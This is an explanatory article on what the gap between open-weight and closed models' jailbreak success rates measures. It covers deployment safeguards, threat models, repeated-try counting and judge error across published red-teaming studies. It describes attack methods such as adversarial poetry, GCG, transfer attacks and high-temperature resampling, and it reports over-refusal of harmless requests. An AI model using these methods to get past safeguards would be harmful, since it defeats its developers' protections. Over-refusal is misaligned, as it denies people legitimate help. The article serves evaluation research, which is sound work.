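# What the gap between open and closed model jailbreak rates measures

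## What is being compared when open and closed models are attacked?

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, and their developers then train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Companies, universities and independent testers try jailbreaks on models to measure how often the jailbreaks succeed, and many publish the results as rankings.

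A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often many billions) that training sets. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 3. People can use a closed model only through its provider's app or programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Published tests often find open-weight models easier to jailbreak, and the public tends to hear this as a fact about the two kinds of model. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four open-weight families and contrasted them with closed models, which it said "typically have more robust safety protocols". That phrase covers both the model's training and any safeguards the company has added around it.

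The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which a judge rules that an attack succeeded under stated conditions. A goal is a specific piece of forbidden help. If testers use a jailbreak to request help with each of 100 harmful goals and get real help with 12, the ASR is 12%. The judge may be a person or a program, and someone has to decide what counts as real help. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of closed models by the research organisation FAR.AI, used a language model to score every response for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content the response contained. Only a response that passed a threshold on all three scores counted as a candidate success.

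A model can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing every request. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which covers dozens of models, therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests about the same subjects. Refusing harmless requests, known as over-refusal, lowers a model's place in the index.

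### One request, sent to a closed service

In a closed service, the model is one component of the deployment stack, which is everything between the user's request and the answer. Stacks differ between providers, and few run every layer, but the parts that companies and researchers have described fit together roughly as follows. Suppose a user uses a jailbreak to ask for help with a dangerous pathogen.

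Account checks come first. The provider may require proof of identity, reserve some capabilities for vetted customers, and close accounts that keep sending harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists user verification and tiered access among the controls its field uses. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme.

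An input filter then checks the prompt before it reaches the main model. The filter is often a smaller language model trained to classify text as safe or malicious. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the filter stops malicious prompts, which also saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

If the pathogen request gets past the filter, the service combines it with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that may include what to refuse. The main model processes the two together and, depending on its training, refuses or starts to comply.

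The provider can also monitor the model while it works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can scan that reasoning for signs of a harmful task. Other monitors use the model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each word. Timm and colleagues recommend both kinds, along with independent filters on input and output.

The output filter runs last. It has more information than the input filter because it can check the request and the drafted answer together. A classifier that passed the prompt as harmless may flag it once the response is attached.

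Finally, the service delivers the answer, blocks it, or hands the request to another model. In an earlier version of Fable, Anthropic handed queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests handed to it. A tester who sends 100 goals to Fable 5 may therefore be counting two models' responses as Fable 5's, and some attacks may fail because Opus 4.8 is too weak to help, even if neither model refuses.

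Any one of the layers can block an attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences, states that an attack on its seven-component stack succeeds only if every component admits it. The study also treats the same components in a different order as a different system, to which the results do not carry over. An ASR measured on a closed service therefore applies only to the components and order in place at the time of the test.

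### The same request on a private machine

Now the same user downloads an open-weight model onto their own computer and types the same request. The user has no account that a provider could close. No filter runs unless the user installs one, and the user writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. The only obstacle left is the model's trained refusals. Researchers call a model run this way, with no protections around it, a bare model. The user can also interfere with how the model generates its answer, as Timm and colleagues point out, or retrain the weights to weaken the refusals.

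A person who downloads a model's weights gets its model-level safeguards but not its system-level ones. A model-level safeguard is a tendency to refuse that training has put into the weights. A system-level safeguard is a protection outside those learned refusals, such as an input filter, an output filter or an account ban. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, describes filters as a check added around an unmodified model. These filters don't change the weights, so a person who obtains the weights does not obtain the filters.

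Papers differ in how they classify borderline defences. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats prompt screening as a separate class from model-level alignment and system-level guardrails. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act and classes safety system prompts as input modification. A safety system prompt is a hybrid, because the provider adds it from outside the model but it works only as far as the model has learned to follow such instructions. An activation monitor is also a hybrid, because it uses the model's internals but takes no part in the model's decision to refuse. Both count as system-level here because a user who runs the weights alone can leave them out.

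GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* classifies both the filtering of training data and the training that follows as model-level interventions. Filtering out dangerous material reduces the harmful information a model can provide, which is different from making it more likely to refuse. A judge who looks only for harmful content in the answer will record a failed attack whether the model refused or lacked the information.

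"Open" and "closed" describe who holds a model's weights, not which protections are running. A company can host an open-weight model behind its own filters, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be relevant to downstream developers who configure their own deployments. Closed services also differ widely. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four closed flagship models. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area of harm, and found 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

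Comparisons tend to pair closed services with open-weight models on their own. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would encounter them under those conditions. This is a reasonable way to compare what attackers face, but it doesn't show how much of any difference comes from the models themselves.

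### What the attacker does

Attacks differ in how much they depend on the target. A static attack is fixed in advance, so nothing in it depends on the target's replies. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static even if it uses a language model to rewrite a prompt once or sends a scripted follow-up message. Attackers develop an adaptive attack against the particular target or defence under test, usually by trial and error. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which they call "dynamic", out of their test because of the cost, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to level off.

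A transfer attack is built on one model and then used unchanged on another. The same text can be an adaptive attack on the first model and a transfer attack on the second. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymised models, and it uses attacks from them in its tests. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such results, a jailbreak that a contestant developed against one model becomes a transfer attack if the testers replay it against a later release.

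Open weights make adaptive attacks easier to build. An attacker with the weights can inspect the model's internals and query it without limit, whereas an attacker outside a closed service sees only the replies and can lose their account. Some tests restrict the attacker further. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium for AI benchmarks, assumes an adversary who submits a single prompt and observes the response, but cannot see weights, classifiers or system prompts. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, access, effort and criteria for success, and two tests with different threat models can report different rates for the same system.

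### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose a test of 100 harmful goals yields an ASR of 60% for an open-weight model and 12% for a closed one. At least five different situations could produce these figures.

| Candidate explanation | How it could produce 60% against 12% |
|---|---|
| Training | The closed model has learned firmer refusals. Run bare, it would still give way on only 12 goals. |
| Filters | Both models, run bare, give way on 60 goals. Filters around the closed model stop 48 of those 60. |
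| Failed transfer | The testers built their attacks on the open model and replayed them. Attacks developed against the closed model would also have met 60 goals. |
| Unequal access | The testers could alter the open model or its settings but could only send messages to the closed one. With equal access the rates would match. |
| Counting | Both models give way on 12% of single attempts. The testers allowed seven attempts per goal on the open model and one on the closed model. |

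In the last row, if every attempt has a 12% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all seven fail is 0.88 to the seventh power, or about 41%, so at least one succeeds on about 59 goals in 100. Real attempts are seldom independent, but the choice of unit matters in real data too. In Gray Swan's published competition figures, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) broke a model, while 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) managed at least one break. The judge's standard can also change the rate, for instance if one tester counts vague answers as successes and another requires usable instructions.

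A single ASR is not enough to separate the five explanations, because it records only how often a judge accepts the final response. A judge may reject a response because the model refused, a filter blocked the exchange, the jailbreak was suited to a different model, or a substitute model could not do the task. Any combination of the explanations can also hold at once, and some contribute to others. For example, testers often resort to transfer attacks because they lack access to the closed model's weights. Separating the explanations takes further measurements that change one thing and keep the rest fixed, such as testing the same model with its filters on and then off. Outsiders can do this with open weights, but for a closed service they usually need the provider's cooperation.

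### Who needs to know

Artificial Analysis presents its index as an aid to people choosing a model, and the cause of a gap can change which model they should choose. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters learns from a bare-model ASR what share of attacks those filters will have to stop, but not how the finished product will compare with a closed service. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which tested only open-weight models, warns that they pose risks when somebody deploys them "without layered security controls". A buyer who plans to add such controls has to judge the model and the controls together.

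A developer needs to know whether a closed model's low ASR comes from training or from filters to decide where to direct effort and to judge whether a good result will last. Much of the resistance that comes from training should survive a release of the weights, at least until somebody alters them, while resistance that comes from filters would be lost. Most developers work on both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate parts of its approach. MLCommons expects systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than bare models, and systems built on a more resilient model to do better still. Testing that forecast requires separate figures for the model and for the system.

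A regulator has to decide whom to hold responsible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, asks governments to require model developers, the inference providers that host and run models, and the deployers that offer them to the public to each secure the systems they control. A rule about refusal training applies to the developer, while a rule about filters applies to whoever operates the service. When downloaded weights run on a private machine, the operator is the user, who may also be the attacker.

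## How large is the gap in published tests, and what was running in each?

Two studies ran the same attacks on open and closed models and published a success rate for each model. The average gaps were 21 and 27 percentage points. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average attack success rate of 45% for closed models and 66% for open-weight ones. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) published rates for 25 models, which average 49% for closed models and 76% for open-weight ones on its hand-written attacks. Both teams attacked the closed models as services, with whatever protections the providers had in place. In both studies, rates within each group differed by more than the gap between the group averages.

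### Tests that cover both kinds of model

Artificial Analysis launched its safety index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models. It tests the closed models with their makers' filters on and the open-weight models with no filters. The index combines four public evaluations with a fifth that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

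The index gives each model a composite score that can't be converted back into an ASR, because it combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. If refusals counted double in the average, for example, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. An open-weight model running locally without classifiers has only its own refusals, so any API refusals raise only closed models' scores.

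Gray Swan's contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and let people adapt their attacks to each reply. Across 24 models, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which belongs to a family that Nvidia publishes with open weights. Two models out of 24 don't establish a gap between open and closed models, though these two fit the usual pattern. The rates look low beside those of Zhou and colleagues because Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, and a persistent attacker sends many messages.

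Gray Swan's tracker separately scores 54 models on jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. The rates differ considerably even among three closed models from November 2026. On the chemical test, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On the biological test, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The tracker's overview labels all three as closed-weight but doesn't list each model's filters, so the fourfold difference on the chemical test could come from training, filters or both.

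Zhou and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, but their study remains useful as history because it published results for every combination of model and attack. The team ran 11 attack methods on ten models, using harmful goals from the public AdvBench collection. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 93.5% of a 400-response sample. The team's software loads open weights directly and reaches OpenAI's models through the company's API.

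GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average attack success rate of 57%, and GPT-4 had 33%. The two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 had 31% and 37%, close to GPT-4's rate. The other six open-weight models ranged from 71% to 88% and averaged 78%. Llama 2 differed from those six by about 44 points, twice the gap between the open and closed averages.

The ranking also changed with the attack. JailBroken succeeded on every goal against GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 6% and 4% of goals against the two Llama 2 models. GCG uses a model's gradients, which a tester can compute only with access to the weights. It succeeded on 12% and 0% of goals against the two GPT models and on between 10% and 94% against the open-weight ones.

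### A study that found no closed advantage

Bisconti and colleagues tested whether harmful requests in verse get past safeguards that stop the same requests in prose. They wrote 20 poems by hand and used DeepSeek-R1 to convert 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. They sent each prompt once to each of the 25 models. Three of the tested models, all open-weight, judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample. The average attack success rate on the 1,200 prompts rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse, and the average for the hand-written poems was 62%.

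The team's per-model figures show an average advantage for closed models, although the team concluded that there was "no systematic advantage for proprietary systems". The 49% and 76% above count Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Mistral's Magistral Medium as closed because their makers have not released the weights. Moving those two into the open-weight group would widen the gap, to 41% against 79%. On the 1,200 converted prompts, the averages are 33% for closed models and 54% for open-weight ones. The gap is much smaller when the same prompts are in plain prose, at 7% against 10%.

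The team's stronger evidence is the range within each group. On the hand-written poems, closed models ranged from 0% for GPT-5 Nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open-weight models from 50% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 95% for two DeepSeek models. These rates are rough because there were only 20 poems. A model jailbroken by ten of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. The rates on 1,200 prompts are much more precise and also vary widely, from 1% to 77% for closed models and from 9% to 77% for open-weight ones.

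It is harder to say what was running. Bisconti and colleagues queried every model with its provider's default safety settings. They say the results reflect standard deployments, but also that they cover only raw model inference, without downstream filters. For a closed model, both can be true only if the provider applies no filters by default, which an outsider can't check. The closed rates are therefore best read as rates for the provider's service, including any filters, rather than for the model alone.

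### Tests that cover one kind of model

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested only closed models, so their July 2026 results show how much closed services can differ. The universal jailbreak counts given earlier, from 63 for Grok 4.5 to none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, depend on a high threshold. The team prepared 72 goals in each of five areas of harm, and a jailbreak counted in an area only if it worked on at least 54 of the 72. Testing every jailbreak on every goal would have cost too much, so the team tried each one on eight goals per area, then on 24 others, and ran the full set only if it had worked on at least half the goals in each round.

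The test counts only jailbreaks that meet the threshold, so a model on which hundreds of jailbreaks each worked on 70% of the goals would score zero, the same as a model that refused everything. This suits the team's purpose of finding out whether an attacker can obtain a reusable tool, but "63 universal jailbreaks" can't be compared with an ASR of 63%.

The cost estimate is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. It was about $58 for Grok 4.5, where about one random candidate in 16 was universal, and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where one in 56 was. The other two models had no successes to average over, so the team calculated a statistical lower bound, which FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives as more than $14,000. This kind of bound depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of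 the model. Even if none of 1,000 random candidates works, a true success rate of about three in 1,000 remains plausible at 95% confidence. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices.

An experienced tester needed far fewer attempts than the random search to find universal jailbreaks for two of the models. The tester built 500 more candidates from the same building blocks, and 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% in the random search. Again, none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

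The team checked its automated judge against 600 responses that people had labelled. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, and not be counted. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the ranking, since the judge missed similar shares of successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The sample also included Claude and GPT models, but few attacks on them succeeded, so it offers little evidence of how many successes the judge would miss on those models.

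The team left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, which matters most for the two models with no universal jailbreaks. An attacker doesn't need adaptive methods to break Grok 4.5, but someone determined to break Claude Fable 5 would probably try them.

In a separate study, *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on 98% to 100% of attempts in every area of harm. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor also still worked without modification. The DeepSeek and Claude tests used different attacks and different measures of success, so the enormous apparent gap between the models is not a like-for-like comparison. The leaderboard project offers one informal comparison. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful goals, and they chose open-weight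 models to rate the goals because closed models often refused.

Open-weight models differ widely too. On 3 December 2026 the model-ranking company Arena published a safety test of 15 of them working as agents that could use tools as well as write text. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request to each model five times in a sandbox without internet access. Other models judged whether the agent had helped. On average the agents complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the US company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, made by the Chinese company MiniMax. With five tries at each request, the average rose to 28.8%. Arena plans to test closed models by the same method, which would allow a direct comparison.

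Government evaluations of Chinese models don't always provide evidence on the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports what the model can do, including how often it can build a working exploit when given a software flaw. Capability affects how much damage a successful jailbreak could cause, but measuring it doesn't show how often jailbreaks succeed.

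### The results side by side

| Test | Models | What was running | Attacks and judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 56, open and closed | Closed: makers' endpoints. Open: local, no safety classifiers | Five evaluations, including one of common adversarial techniques | Composite score, not an ASR |
| Gray Swan contest, November 2026 | 24 | Not listed in the overview | Adaptive attacks by contestants | 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt |
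| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 2 closed, 8 open | Closed: OpenAI's API. Open: weights loaded directly | 11 methods; GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Closed 45%, open 66% |
| Bisconti and colleagues, 2025 | 13 closed, 12 open | Providers' default settings | 20 hand-written poems; three models as judges | Closed 49%, open 76% |
| Bisconti and colleagues, 2025 | The same 25 | Providers' default settings | 1,200 converted prompts; same judges | Closed 33%, open 54% |
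| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | 4 closed flagships | Providers' APIs, with any filters | 1,000 random static jailbreaks; GPT-5.4 mini as judge | 63, 18, 0 and 0 universal jailbreaks |
| *Security Stress Test*, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open | Built-in safeguards | Low-skill attacks, one of them public | 98% to 100% |
| Arena, in 凤凰网科技, December 2026 | 15 open | Agents in an offline sandbox | 735 dangerous requests; other models as judges | 3.6% to 44.2% of runs |

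None of these tests gives a rate for a closed model with its filters switched off. The closest to a controlled comparison is in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, where two open-weight models, Mistral Large and the much smaller Ministral 8B, each earned a grade of "Fair" through an API and "Good" with output moderation added. The benchmark's prompts are mostly plain hazardous requests, so the grades don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but they do show that adding moderation can raise a grade without any change to the model. Among open-weight models tested without added moderation, Phi 3.5 Mini earned "Good" and OLMo 7B earned "Poor".

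### Who made the model, when, and how large it is

Jailbreak rates vary more by developer than by whether a model is open or closed. In Bisconti and colleagues' results for the hand-written poems, the developer accounts for about 79% of the variance among the 25 models' rates, while open or closed status accounts for about 20%. Sorting the 25 models into nine groups at random would account for about a third of the variance, so the 79% somewhat overstates how much the developer matters, but the difference is still large.

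Most of the gap in that study comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which made six of the 13 closed models. Those six had the lowest rates of any closed models on the converted prompts. Removing both companies' models, including OpenAI's two open-weight ones, reduces the gap from more than 20 points to four or five. The averages become 76% for closed models and 80% for open-weight ones on the hand-written poems, and 57% and 62% on the converted prompts. These data fit a general claim about closed models less well than the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic protect their services unusually well.

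Three developers in the study had both open and closed models. Comparing models from the same developer rules out the developer as an explanation for the gap, but the results are inconsistent. Mistral's closed Magistral Medium was jailbroken more often than its two open-weight models on both sets of prompts. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max was jailbroken more often than the open-weight Qwen3-32B on the hand-written poems (90% against 70%) but less often on the converted prompts (55% against 69%). OpenAI's closed models were jailbroken less often than its open-weight models on both sets, but the size of the gap varied widely. On the hand-written poems, the rate was 10% for GPT-5 and 50% for gpt-oss-120b, while on the converted prompts the rates were 6% and 9%. On the converted prompts, gpt-oss-120b also had a lower rate than every closed model from Google, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba.

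A provider can also influence refusals through its service instead of the model's weights. *RefusalBench*, which gave identical biology research prompts to 19 models in May 2026, recorded refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher on Anthropic's API, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 78 times after accounting for similarities among responses from the same model. The same reason code appeared on 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, and the study attributes the effect to the route of access, not the weights. The prompts contained no jailbreaks, so the results reflect readiness to refuse, which may include over-refusal, and don't translate directly to an ASR.

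Release dates also complicate the averages. The poetry study tested closed models from the second half of 2025, but its open-weight group includes a version of Mistral Large from November 2024. Newer models aren't reliably safer, however. Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

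Larger models were not consistently harder to break. Most of the open-weight models that Zhou and colleagues tested had about 7 or 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single powerful graphics card, while GPT-4 was the leading model of its day. Within both the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, however, the 13-billion-parameter version had the higher ASR. Bisconti and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT-5 family, with ASRs of 10%, 5% and 0% from largest to smallest. They suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. If so, a low ASR partly reflects limited ability. OpenAI's two open-weight models showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 65% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 120-billion-parameter one.

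The choice of harms can matter more than any of this. Across all 25 models, the hand-written poem about code injection (making someone else's software run an attacker's commands) succeeded 84% of the time, while the one about psychological abuse succeeded 24% of the time. Arena's open-weight agents went along with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Timm and colleagues chose weapons and hacking partly because developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. A test limited to those harms may therefore find a larger gap between the best closed services and open-weight models than a test on fraud or defamation would.

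## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Zhou and colleagues' averages of 66% for open-weight models and 45% for closed ones can be used to compare safety only if both measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail this condition. In their medical analogy, more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one. This doesn't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

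### What an attack success rate estimates

A tester tries a sample of attacks and goals, but usually wants to know how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed against the system in general. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three parts of the threat model. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful help. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test's goals are meant to represent. The conditions cover the attacker's access and resources, including the number of tries.

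Two ASRs can be compared if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, which the team calls conceptual coherence, and if each ASR measures its own probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity. Testing more goals doesn't fix a failure of either kind, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. HarmBench is a public collection of 400 harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends them to the model directly and uses a different judge. Comparing a score from each source would therefore mean comparing resistance to attack with readiness to refuse a plain request.

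The success criterion can change the size of a gap and the order of the models. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent 480 disguised biomedical requests to five deployed systems and graded how much each response disclosed. When any technically detailed answer counted as a success, the rate was 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max. When only a complete workflow counted, the rates were 0.2%, 5.8% and 4.0%, respectively. The stricter criterion shrank the gap between Claude and Qwen from 55 percentage points to about four and put DeepSeek above Qwen, though by only about nine responses.

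The choice of requests matters too, because some requests labelled harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and the team found that one of these clearly violated the OpenAI policy it was based on, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Answering a harmless request still counts as a jailbreak, so an overcautious service that refuses it gets a lower ASR without being any safer.

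### One try or 392

The team's main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who developed an attack that changes only the settings a model uses to generate text. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier. They generated one response per request for GCG, but for their own attack they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The 31% is therefore the success rate of a single response, while the 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds.

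If each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 98%, so a tester could truthfully report an ASR of 1% per try or 98% within 392 tries for the same attack on the same model.

To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues generated 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each word is. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. Repeated tries magnify small chances. A request that succeeds 5% of the time, for example, has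 a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

To test the effect of repetition alone, the team then sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and both include the harmless requests described above, so neither is a good estimate of danger. But the result shows that a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries of the plain request.

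The formula applies to one goal at a time, not to an average across goals. Two models can both have an ASR of 10% on single tries but very different ASRs after 50 tries. If every goal on the first model succeeds 10% of the time, its ASR rises above 99%. If a tenth of the goals on the second model always succeed and the rest never do, its ASR stays at 10%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured success over up to 1,000 tries at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to letters did worse on single tries than ADV-LLM, a trained attack generator, but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

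To avoid running 1,000 tries per request, Feng and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the result from 100. They fitted a curve (a beta distribution) to the spread of success rates across requests, and its predictions were off by 1.7 points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula gave predictions that were off by 12 points on average. That method assigns a probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 tries, even if its true chance is one in 500.

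The study tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, with two judges. These are the results after 1,000 tries:

| Attack | HarmBench's judge: open / closed | General language-model judge: open / closed |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 100% / 75% | 99% / 72% |
| Random letter changes | 98% / 93% | 88% / 89% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99% / 100% | 93% / 98% |

The open-weight model is clearly weaker only against ADV-LLM, an attack trained on a closely related Llama model. For the random letter changes, switching judges turns a five-point gap into a tie. With this many tries, most rates are also too high to leave much room for a gap.

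A tester with open weights also controls the temperature and pays only for computing time, while the provider of a closed model decides which settings to expose and charges for each request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out closed models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. A study can therefore easily compare the best of 50 high-temperature responses from an open model with one default response from a closed model. To compare how firmly the models refuse, a tester should give both the same settings and number of tries. If the goal is to compare what an attacker could obtain, the test should allow the extra settings and tries available with the open model, and the report should include the number of tries and the cost for each model.

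### When the judge errs more on one system

Two systems that are equally easy to jailbreak can still get different ASRs if the judge makes different mistakes on them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly accepts. If the true success rate is *a*, the ASR that a tester can expect to measure is

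E(ASR) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For 100 attacks on each system, it works out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes the judge accepts, out of 50 | 45 (TPR 0.90) | 38 (TPR 0.76) |
| Failed attacks the judge accepts, out of 50 | 15 (FPR 0.30) | 8 (FPR 0.16) |
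| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 60% | 46% |

If system A were an open-weight model and system B a closed one, a reader would see a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the judge.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* checked the HarmBench judge against people and found that they agreed on 82% of the responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on the same human-labelled responses and found that overall accuracy can be misleading. On a set of 330 responses, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, yet about a third of the responses it flagged as successes were not. A judge that labelled every response a failure would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the 330 were real successes.

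False positives matter most for the most robust systems. Suppose 1% of attacks on a closed service really succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5.8%, the lowest FPR that Mu found on the larger of two datasets. The measured ASR would be about 6.6%, of which about 5.7 percentage points would be false positives. The error should be smaller when most responses are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, but small differences between two low ASRs still call for caution.

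There is good evidence that judges' errors vary from system to system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful help but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% versus 40%), while a judge built on ChatGPT gave it a higher one (64% versus 36%).

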